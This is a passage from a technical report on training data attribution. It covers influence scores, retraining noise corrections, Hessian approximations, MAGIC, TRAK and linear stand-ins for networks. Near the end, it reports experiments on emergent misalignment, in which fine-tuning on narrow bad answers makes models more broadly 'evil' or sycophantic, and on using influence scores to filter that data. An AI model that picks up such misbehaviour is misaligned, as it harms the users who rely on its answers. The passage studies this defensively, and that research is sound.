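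If so, scores should predict average effects better than effects on one particular run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this by pruning the training data of ten image transformers. In one version, they removed the 5,000 images ranked most harmful by each network's own scores, then retrained with the same seed. In the other, they averaged the scores over all ten networks and removed one shared set of 5,000. Both versions improved test accuracy, but the shared set improved it more on average. If the scores had been accurate for individual runs, the tailored sets should have done at least as well. However, averaging also cancels errors in the scores, which could also explain the shared set's advantage.

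Results depend heavily on how a tester summarizes the distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 random groups, each a tenth of the data, and retrained with 50 seeds per group. For the concrete network, the two groups that changed the mean most matched the top two by Wasserstein distance 47% of the time, but matched the top two by change in variance only 8% of the time. Of the methods they tested, only differentiating through training predicted the changes in variance well. The choice of summary hardly matters for a converged ridge logistic regression, because it does not vary between seeds.

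### Correcting the LDS for training noise

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise slowly. With 20 runs per subset, the measured correlation for ResNet-9 is still about 8% too low. On a fixed budget, more runs per subset also mean fewer subsets. In November 2026, Vary and colleagues published a correction that avoids most of this trade-off:

1. Train at least two networks on each subset, with different seeds.
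2. Estimate the noise from how much networks trained on the same subset differ.
3. Average the outputs for each subset and compute the variance of these averages across subsets.
4. Subtract the noise that remains in the averages, and use the corrected variance to compute the correlation.

Suppose the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 3.43, as for ResNet-9. Averages over two runs then have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. The correction multiplies the correlation by √2.715, so an uncorrected correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.49.

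Under Vary and colleagues' error bounds, halving the error takes eight times as many retrainings with plain averaging but four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over 20 runs. Many papers report an LDS based on five runs per subset, which is too low because of noise. Vary and colleagues could estimate this five-run LDS just as accurately with two to five times fewer retrainings. They could also use the scores from a few networks to predict the LDS of a larger ensemble, usually to within 0.01.

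A second correction removes the bias from using too few subsets. With M subsets, the corrected estimate is

[(M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall] / (M − 2)

where Kendall is Kendall's tau for the same data. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and even four subsets gave a typical error of only 3.2%. But Vary and colleagues averaged 40 runs per subset in that test, so four subsets still meant 160 networks. To check all their corrections, they trained 12,000 ResNet-9 networks and fine-tuned 8,000 copies each of two language models, BERT and GPT-2.

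Both corrections give a better estimate of a method's overall accuracy, but neither recovers the true effect of removing any particular subset. Extra test examples cannot replace extra retrainings because, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, all test queries evaluated on one retrained model share the same training run.

### Testing better Hessians against averaged retraining

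Averaged retraining can be used to test whether a more accurate Hessian gives better influence scores on a neural network. It may not, because the assumptions behind the influence formula fail there. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. One network, with eight narrow layers, had only about 3,000 parameters, so they could compute its full Hessian. In each setting they drew 100 random halves of the data and trained 50 networks on each half, for a total of 5,000 networks per setting. They computed the LDS for scores based on the full Hessian, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

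They tested each approximate inverse by multiplying a training gradient by it and then by the true Hessian, which should give back the original gradient. The error is the squared distance between the result and the original gradient, divided by the squared length of the original. They used this test because they trained without weight decay and the Hessian was singular or nearly so, which makes its inverse undefined or too unreliable to use as a reference, as one would on a convex model. For the three emails, replacing the curvature of 2.329 with 1 gives back 2.329 times the original gradient, an error of 1.329², or 1.77.

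Matrices with a lower error generally gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian scored at least as high as the Gauss–Newton version, followed in order by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Every method's LDS fell as depth increased, and the differences between methods shrank as training approached convergence.

The next table shows how much of the total gap between the full Hessian and K-FAC comes from each of the four approximations for the eight-layer network. The three figures in each cell are for 10, 100 and 1,000 passes through the data.

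| Approximation added | Share of the matrix error | Share of the lost LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 4%, 3%, 0% | 72%, 19%, 5% |
| Block-diagonal | 7%, 13%, 8% | 13%, 26%, 47% |
| EK-FAC | 30%, 27%, 51% | −2%, 30%, 9% |
| K-FAC | 60%, 58%, 41% | 18%, 24%, 39% |

The approximation with the largest matrix error is often not the one that reduces accuracy the most. After 10 passes, the Gauss–Newton step causes 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the lost LDS. Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's incorrect eigenvalues cause most of the matrix error and most of the lost LDS. Their figures support the first claim in most settings, but K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the lost LDS.

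The error measure may explain part of the mismatch, because it penalizes underestimates of curvature far more than overestimates. Making the curvature in some direction ten times too small gives an error of (10 − 1)² = 81 there, while making it ten times too large gives an error of only (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, even though this removes 90% of the predicted shift in that direction.

Hong and colleagues tested only small, fully connected networks on one data set. They also discarded every eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in size and did not try other thresholds, so the ranking could depend on that threshold.

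### What ASTRA gained from more accurate products

Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit on larger networks, including ResNet-9 and GPT-2. Their method, ASTRA, computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product for a damped Gauss–Newton Hessian. It starts with EK-FAC's answer, multiplies it by that Hessian and subtracts the result from the test gradient. It then applies EK-FAC's inverse to the difference to correct the answer. Enough repetitions remove EK-FAC's errors, so EK-FAC's accuracy affects only the speed.

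The earlier example of emails containing "prize" or "invoice" shows why this is faster than LiSSA. The true curvatures are 0.98 for "prize" and 25.0 for "invoice". LiSSA has to take steps small enough for the steeper "invoice" direction, so after 20 updates from zero, the "prize" part of its answer is still about 45% too small. EK-FAC is exact in that example, so suppose the solver uses K-FAC's inverse instead, with curvatures of 7.42 and 18.6. After 20 updates, the "prize" part is only 6% too small.

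ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 updates, while LiSSA can take thousands. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, partly because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers. Averaging the scores of several networks helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver limits accuracy in some settings, while in others the assumption of a single best set of parameters does. That assumption matters less when scores are averaged.

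They also measured how much the flat directions matter. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they computed scores using only directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold. The LDS fell substantially when they kept only the steepest directions. During the calculation, the LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged.

The reference was expensive even for a small language model. For the GPT-2 experiment alone, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models.

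### Differentiating through one fixed run

Fixing the seed removes the noise completely. With the same starting weights, data order and other random choices, each training set leads to exactly one network. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the resulting task of predicting how one particular network would have turned out with different training data single-model attribution.

The final weights are then a function of the weight on each training example, and this function can have a derivative even if the loss is not convex and training stops early. The three emails with λ = 1 show the calculation. Two steps of gradient descent from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2 give θ = 0.301, well short of the minimum at 0.410. If C's weight is slightly lower during training, θ after the first step changes at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per unit of weight removed, where 0.5 is the slope of C's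 loss at zero. The second step multiplies this rate by 1 − 0.2 × 2.456 = 0.509, because the curvature partly reverses this change, and adds 0.2 × 0.550, where 0.550 is the slope of C's loss at the new θ. The final rate is 0.161.

| Effect of removing C after two training steps | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Derivative through the two steps | 0.161 |
| Repeating the two steps without C | 0.166 |
| Influence formula at θ = 0.301 | 0.239 |

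The influence formula overestimates the change by 44%, because it assumes that training continues to a minimum.

MAGIC computes the same kind of derivative in reverse. It starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final weights and works back through the training steps, adding up each example's contribution. One backward pass scores every training example for one test example. To save memory, MAGIC stores only some of the intermediate states and recomputes the others.

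Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on Gemma-2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then removed random sets of 1% of the examples and repeated the fine-tuning. MAGIC's predicted losses on test questions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than random guessing. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the best alternative. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes in loss well. Its predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because it relies on a derivative, which describes only small changes.

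The comparison puts EK-FAC and TRAK at a disadvantage because their scores describe the average over random seeds, so they cannot predict the part of a network's response to a deletion that is specific to its seed. MAGIC instead differentiates through the same training run that the test repeats.

For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC takes 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and EK-FAC and TRAK take 20 to 100 times as long. But the computation for EK-FAC and TRAK hardly grows with the number of test images, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. Scoring the 2,000 test images that Vary and colleagues used would take MAGIC as much computation as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs.

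The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that slightly changing the weight on an example changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple alternative is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

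Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that when a model is retrained without one example, all the later examples can move into different batches, even with a fixed seed. MAGIC avoids this by leaving each deleted example in its batch with a weight of zero.

When the training data has few enough pieces, fixing the seed makes a complete reference possible. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* describes retraining with one seed on every possible subset, which gives exact effects for that seed but not the average over seeds. The number of subsets doubles with each additional piece, so 12 pieces require 4,096 runs.

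### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low training loss. They record the loss on every example for each set of weights. In this report's sign convention, the score is the covariance between the training example's loss and the test loss across these samples. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the training example is helpful.

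The ordinary formula is the leading term of this covariance wherever the formula is valid. Near a minimum, the weights approximately follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix H⁻¹. If both losses are roughly linear over that region, their covariance is approximately ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ, which is the influence score. For a network with flat directions, Kreer and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights, which serves the same purpose as damping.

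In retraining experiments by Kreer and colleagues, the method matched the best approximations of classical influence functions and often outperformed strong baselines. It suits a small number of test examples, or scores for individual words, because it skips EK-FAC's compute-heavy preparation. But every sampled set of weights requires computing the loss on all the training and test examples under study. Sampling can also be unreliable on networks, and the strength of the penalty and the amount of random movement help define what the score measures. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose these settings.

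### How the references compare with a convex refit

| Reference | Is there one answer? | Noise | Cost | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit of a converged ridge model | Yes | Only numerical error | One fit per deletion | What would the model be without this data? |
| Average over seeds | Yes, for a fixed training procedure | Shrinks as runs are added | Typically 1,000 to 12,000 runs per experiment | How would the average model change? |
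| Distribution over seeds | Yes, but its summaries can disagree | Shrinks as runs are added | Dozens to hundreds of runs per deletion | How would the range of possible models change? |
| Repeat of one fixed run | One for each seed | None if the run repeats exactly | One run per deletion | How would this network have turned out? |

All four references give the same removal effect on a converged ridge model, so testing a method there cannot show which of them it estimates on a network. The proximal Bregman response function measures something else, a local adjustment to the existing network.

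For the same reason, LDS figures computed against different references are not comparable. MAGIC's 0.97 on Gemma-2B is for one fixed run with 1% of the data removed, while ASTRA's typical 0.5 is for averages over seeds with half the data removed. A developer deciding what to leave out of the next model needs the average over seeds, because the next run will have a new seed. Someone investigating a model already in use needs the fixed run, which can be repeated only if its developers recorded the seed, the order of the data and the rest of the training set-up.

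## Linear models as stand-ins for larger networks

Retraining a network is often too expensive, so people sometimes compute exact scores on a linear model and treat them as scores for the network. There are three ways to build the linear model:

- **Frozen features.** Run every training example through the trained network, record the outputs of one layer, and fit a logistic regression to them. The score is exact about refitting that regression while the rest of the network stays fixed.
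- **Linearisation.** Replace the network's output with its tangent at the trained weights, which is linear in the weights. The score is exact about refitting this tangent model, in which every weight can move.
- **A separate model.** Fit a logistic regression to the same raw data, such as pixels or word counts. The score is exact about that regression, which has no connection to the network except the data.

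The earlier spam filter with two weights, a and b, shows how much the choice matters. With λ = 0.1, training takes it to a = b = 0.814, so the product θ = ab is 0.663. With a frozen, the feature is 0.814 times the word count, and only b can change. The separate model is the original one-parameter logistic regression with λ = 0.1. Removing C, the legitimate email, changes θ as follows:

| Model | Exact prediction | After refitting |
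|---|---|---|
| Frozen a, refitted b | 0.522 | 0.948 |
| Linearised filter | 0.556 | 1.168 |
| Separate logistic regression | 0.561 | 1.156 |
| The two-weight filter itself | 0.593 | 1.733 |

Each prediction is the exact derivative for the model in its row. The four predictions are similar, but the effects of refitting differ. When the weight a is frozen, θ rises about half as far as when both weights are retrained, because without C the best value of a is 1.548. This is an extreme case, since removing C leaves the data separable.

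### What frozen features leave out

Feature learning makes a much larger difference in real networks. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) counted a training image as memorised if removing it from the training set lowers the network's chance of classifying it correctly by at least 25 percentage points. They trained 4,000 copies of the image network ResNet50, each on a random 70% of the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-100 training set. For each image, they compared the copies trained with it to those trained without it.

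They also tried a shortcut that reduced the training time by a factor of 720. They trained one ResNet50 on all the images and recorded the outputs of its next-to-last layer. Then they fitted 4,000 linear classifiers to those outputs, again using random 70% subsets.

| | Full networks | Linear classifiers on frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| Average test accuracy | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Memorised training images | 18,099 | 38 |

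The accuracies suggest that the shortcut failed because the linear classifiers' features still came from all the images. With those features, the classifiers did almost as well as the network trained on all the images, which reached 75.9%. If the network has learned to place an unusual photograph among others of its class, leaving the photograph out of the last layer's training set doesn't move it. Feldman and Zhang refitted the classifiers instead of using the influence formula, so computing the scores more accurately would not have helped.

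The classifiers also gave misleading results for pairs of images. They produced 457 pairs in which a training image raised the accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. Most of these pairs did not look alike, whereas most of the pairs from the full networks did.

A frozen-feature score also omits any example that shaped only the features. Suppose a hospital takes an image network that a company trained on a million photographs, and fits a logistic regression to its features for 2,000 X-rays. The exact score ranks the X-rays, but the photographs have no score because they are not in the regression's training objective, even though the features depend on them. This is the right score for deciding which X-ray labels to check, because the hospital would refit only the regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins's tests on photographs and sounds, described earlier, were of this kind.

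A probe is a linear model fitted to a network's internal activations to detect some property, such as whether a text is toxic. Exact influence scores for the probe identify the labelled examples that most affect it, but not the training data that led the network to represent toxicity.

### Representer points

Representer point selection, which splits a prediction into one contribution per training example, also relies on frozen features when someone applies it to a network. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network whose last layer multiplies the features f by a weight matrix W. Their objective is the average loss plus λ‖W‖². Setting its gradient with respect to W to zero gives

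W = Σ αᵢfᵢᵀ, with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂ℓᵢ/∂uᵢ

where uᵢ is the vector of outputs for training example i. The outputs for a test example are therefore the sum of αᵢ(fᵢ·f_test) over the training set. An example contributes a lot if the network fits it badly and its features resemble those of the test example.

The derivation uses only the gradient for the last layer, so the earlier layers can be non-convex. But the last layer must have a ridge penalty, because the formula for αᵢ divides by λ, and the gradient for that layer must be very close to zero, or the contributions will not add up to the output. Yeh and colleagues therefore finish training the last layer with a more precise optimiser such as L-BFGS.

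Many existing networks have no such penalty. For these, Yeh and colleagues fit a new, penalised last layer to reproduce the original network's probabilities. On VGG-16, an image network, this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the new and original probabilities was almost 1. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. With the softmax loss, αᵢ then depends on the difference between the original and new probabilities, so the training label affects αᵢ only through its earlier effect on the original network.

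The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) counts the reliance on the last layer as a disadvantage compared with influence functions, which can use the whole model. When Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs, the two methods found about the same number of wrong labels. But the model in that test was a logistic regression, so the result does not show whether a last layer can stand in for a network.

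### Scores from different layers

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) compares scores from different layers of the same network and argues that last-layer scores are poor because different examples have similar gradients there. Large gradients from many examples can then cancel during training, so the weights barely change even though the scores are large. The paper recommends using the first layer, where cancellation is weakest. It limits this argument to networks trained as a whole to produce a classification score, and notes that the argument may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned.

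Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added wrong labels to eight language tasks, fine-tuned each model, and computed scores separately for the word embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the classification head (the last layer). For each set of scores, they then removed the 30% of examples ranked lowest and fine-tuned again. They repeated the whole experiment with ten seeds.

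The classification head was usually the worst layer for computing influence scores. On Mistral 7B, using scores from the best layers to choose which examples to remove gave 10–15% higher accuracy than using scores from the worst layers. Early and middle attention layers usually did best on the larger models. The amount of cancellation in a layer barely predicted how useful its scores were, which undermines the earlier explanation for the last layer's poor results.

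The last layer may still contain useful information. Instead of averaging scores over validation examples, Vitel and Chhabra let each validation example vote for the training examples it ranked lowest. This moved the head's gradient dot products from 12th to first in their ranking of configurations for Mistral, probably because averaging had let a few very large scores dominate. On Llama-3.2 1B, however, removing examples based on any layer's averaged scores worked no better than removing them at random.

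In these experiments, scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly with each other, so the choice of layer changes the ranking. The experiments used approximate scores and measured accuracy after filtering, so they do not test how well an exact last-layer score predicts the effect of removing training data.

### How TRAK turns a network into a logistic regression

TRAK includes every layer. Park and colleagues designed it to reduce a network to a logistic regression, for which Pregibon's formula already gives good estimates of removal effects. It has five steps:

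1. Linearise the network. Let u be the log-odds of an example's correct class, and let g be the gradient of u with respect to all the weights, computed at the trained weights θ̂. Replace u(θ) with u(θ̂) + g·(θ − θ̂). The loss is log(1 + exp(−u)), so this gives a logistic regression with the gradients as features and a fixed offset for each example.
2. Compress every gradient from d entries to k by random projection. Call the result φ.
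3. Compute (1 − p) φ_testᵀ(Σφφᵀ)⁻¹φ for each training example, where p is the probability of its correct class. This estimates how much the test example's log-odds would fall if the training example were missing.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data. Average the errors, 1 − p, separately from the rest of the formula, then multiply the two averages.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the others by the same amount. Choose that amount by checking which value best predicts the outputs of some retrained networks.

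For a binary classifier, linearising the network at θ̂ gives a logistic regression whose loss has the same gradient there as the network's. If the network has converged, θ̂ therefore also minimises the regression's loss. The regression's Hessian at θ̂ is the network's Gauss–Newton Hessian, so an exact influence score for the linearised model is the network's Gauss–Newton influence score, which EK-FAC approximates.

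TRAK does not compute that exact score, even without the projection. The formula in step 3 omits both the division by 1 − h used in the Newton-step estimate and the weights p(1 − p) in the curvature. These weights are at most 1/4, so omitting them makes an example's score for its own output at least four times too small.

It can also change the ranking. In the earlier example of emails with "prize" or "invoice", the curvatures become 40 and 100, in the same ratio as K-FAC's. TRAK's formula therefore wrongly ranks the "invoice" spam above the "prize" spam, as K-FAC does. Park and colleagues found that neither omission made much difference on the networks they tested.

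### Which steps distort the scores

Tong and colleagues worked out how large an error each step introduces as the numbers of examples and parameters grow. They compared a training example's influence on its own prediction, which is usually large, with its influence on an unrelated test example, which is usually small.

In both cases, linearisation causes an error of the same order as the influence itself, so the sizes of the scores are unreliable. The full leave-one-out formula adds an error smaller by a factor of about √n. Projection shrinks large influences more than small ones.

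In one simulation with three classes and 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the large influences by the 95th percentile of the small ones. A ratio above 1 means nearly all the large influences exceed nearly all the small ones.

| Scores | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True removal effects | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| Projected to 75% of the dimensions | 1.42 |
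| Projected to 50% | 1.11 |
| Projected to 25% | 0.89 |
| Projected to 10% | 0.42 |

Linearisation inflated both the typical large influences and the largest of the unrelated ones by 60% to 80%. Because these errors were similar in size, they mostly rescaled the scores, and the strong influences stayed separate from the weak ones. TRAK can therefore find highly influential examples even when it ranks them in the wrong order, if the projection keeps enough dimensions. Tong and colleagues proved their main results only for models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most modern networks.

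Park and colleagues justify the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that random projections approximately preserve dot products. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that a score also depends on an inverse matrix, which the lemma does not cover. A one-dimensional projection can get even the sign of the weighted similarity wrong. In the example of two pixels that are usually dark together, the exact value was −0.26, but keeping only the first pixel gives 2 × 1/10 = 0.2, and keeping only the difference between the pixels gives −0.5.

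Hu and colleagues proved that without ridge or damping, a projection to k dimensions preserves the scores for every pair of gradients only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In a large network, this rank is typically close to the number of training examples. With a penalty or damping of λ, k needs to grow only with the effective dimension, Σμ/(μ + λ), where the μ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. This sum, which is also the total leverage in a ridge model, can be far smaller than the rank. The guarantee limits the error relative to how strongly the two examples influence themselves, so a small score between two highly influential examples can still be badly wrong.

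### Small networks and separate linear models

Another way to save compute is to study a smaller network. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets, including Wikipedia text and several selections of web data. They checked whether the training sets that gave small models a low loss did the same for the largest model.

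The small models' losses usually tracked those of the largest model. The correlation was high for models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest. Models with 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less compute, agreed well with the largest model on four of the six test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. On some tasks, the small models' losses were informative even though their answers were no better than guesses.

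Comparing whole training sets is easier than ranking single examples. For the second problem, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on image networks of different widths and used them to predict the outputs of the largest network:

| Data | Scores from the largest network | Scores from much smaller networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | LDS of 0.21 | LDS of 0.19 with a network 1,000 times smaller |
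| CIFAR-10 | Best or close to it | Large drop only beyond 1,000 times smaller |

On ImageNet, the small networks' scores were nearly as accurate as the largest network's own, but those had an LDS of only 0.21, which left little room for a drop. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low figure to the limits of current methods and to retraining noise. Better methods might reveal larger differences between small and large networks.

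Feldman and Zhang also found that ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet largely memorised the same CIFAR-100 images as ResNet50, and that the differences were closely related to differences in accuracy.

All these stand-ins are neural networks that learn their own features, so their agreement is not evidence for a linear model fitted to pixels or word counts. The closest evidence on such a model comes from *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024), which tested ways of selecting web text to train language models with 125 million parameters. One method, which used logistic regression on simple text features to find pages that resembled the target task, did not consistently beat random selection on two of the four tasks. Selection with TRAK-style scores improved performance on all four.

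This comparison is only indirect, because the logistic regression learned to recognise similar text rather than perform the task, and Engstrom and colleagues ranked the text by the regression's output, not by influence scores. But it shows that the data a linear model scores as relevant may not be the data that helps a network.

### Attribution to a direction inside the network

A linear probe can also define the behaviour to explain, without replacing the network. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start with a direction v in the activations of one layer that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". They measure how strongly the activations for a test prompt point along v, and replace the test-loss gradient in the influence formula with the gradient of this measure. The rest of the formula still uses gradients through the network and an EK-FAC approximation of the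 Hessian. The resulting scores rank the network's fine-tuning data, whereas an exact score for the probe would rank the examples used to fit the probe.

Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster methods by dropping parts of the formula. Projection difference measures the difference along v between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer. Vector filter uses only the activations for the training answer. On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian, while projection difference took 142 seconds and vector filter took 57.

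They tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly more generally. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four data sets. Half of each set was harmless, and the bad half contained extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics, depending on the set. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the answers for evil and sycophancy.

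Concept Influence separated the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions did on every data set. The fast methods were competitive on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions, but vector filter sometimes failed entirely on mathematics, which doesn't resemble them. Scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four data sets, so changing the measured quantity changed the ranking considerably.

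In a test on real data, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers:

| Training data | Instruction-following score | Evil score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38 | 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5% by vector filter | 67 | 0.8 |

The fastest method gave the best overall result here, but the evil scores were all so low that there was little harm to remove.

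### When a stand-in's ranking carries over

Anyone who uses a linear model's exact scores to rank a network's training data relies on an argument like this:

1. The linear model uses the same features as the network, and those features would stay the same if the data changed.
2. The examples that matter to the network are in the linear model's training set and matter there too.
3. The linear model ranks those examples in the same order as the network's removal effects would.

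Therefore, its exact scores rank the network's training data correctly.

A linear model on frozen features satisfies the first half of the first premise by construction, but a network's features usually change when it retrains. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) looks for a linear model, built from a measure of similarity between examples, whose outputs match the network's, but matching outputs is not enough. In the two-weight filter, the version with the weight a frozen gives exactly the same outputs as the full filter before C is removed, yet removing C changes it only about half as much. Linearisation does better in that example because all the weights can change, but its features are still the gradients from before the deletion. A separate model on raw data does not use the network's features at all.

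The second premise fails for pretraining data when the linear model is trained only on the fine-tuning data. It can also fail for examples in both training sets. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, for example, thousands of memorised images had almost no effect on the linear classifiers. The agreement between small and large networks supports this premise only for stand-ins that learn features.

The third premise has some support if a rough ranking is enough. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that a linearised model can separate strong influences from weak ones. But the weak correlations between layers in Vitel and Chhabra's experiments make it unlikely that a last layer generally reproduces the full network's ranking.

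These premises do not matter if only the linear part will ever be refitted, as in the hospital example. The network is then a fixed way of computing features, and the usual checks for a convex model are enough.

In every other case, the most direct check is to retrain the network. A developer who wants to remove the 1,000 examples that the linear model ranks as most harmful can train several networks without them and several without 1,000 random examples from the same classes, then compare the average results. By the formula given earlier, eight networks per group are enough if the difference is as large as one standard deviation between seeds.

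Using the whole ranking requires a broader test. The developer can compute the LDS of the linear model's scores on a few dozen random halves of the data, using Vary and colleagues' noise correction. If the network is too large for this, the developer can use a smaller network of the same kind, but this assumes that the two networks respond to data in the same way. Either test supports the scores only for similar data and a similar use. For example, vector filter's success on medical advice would have been a poor reason to trust it on mathematics.
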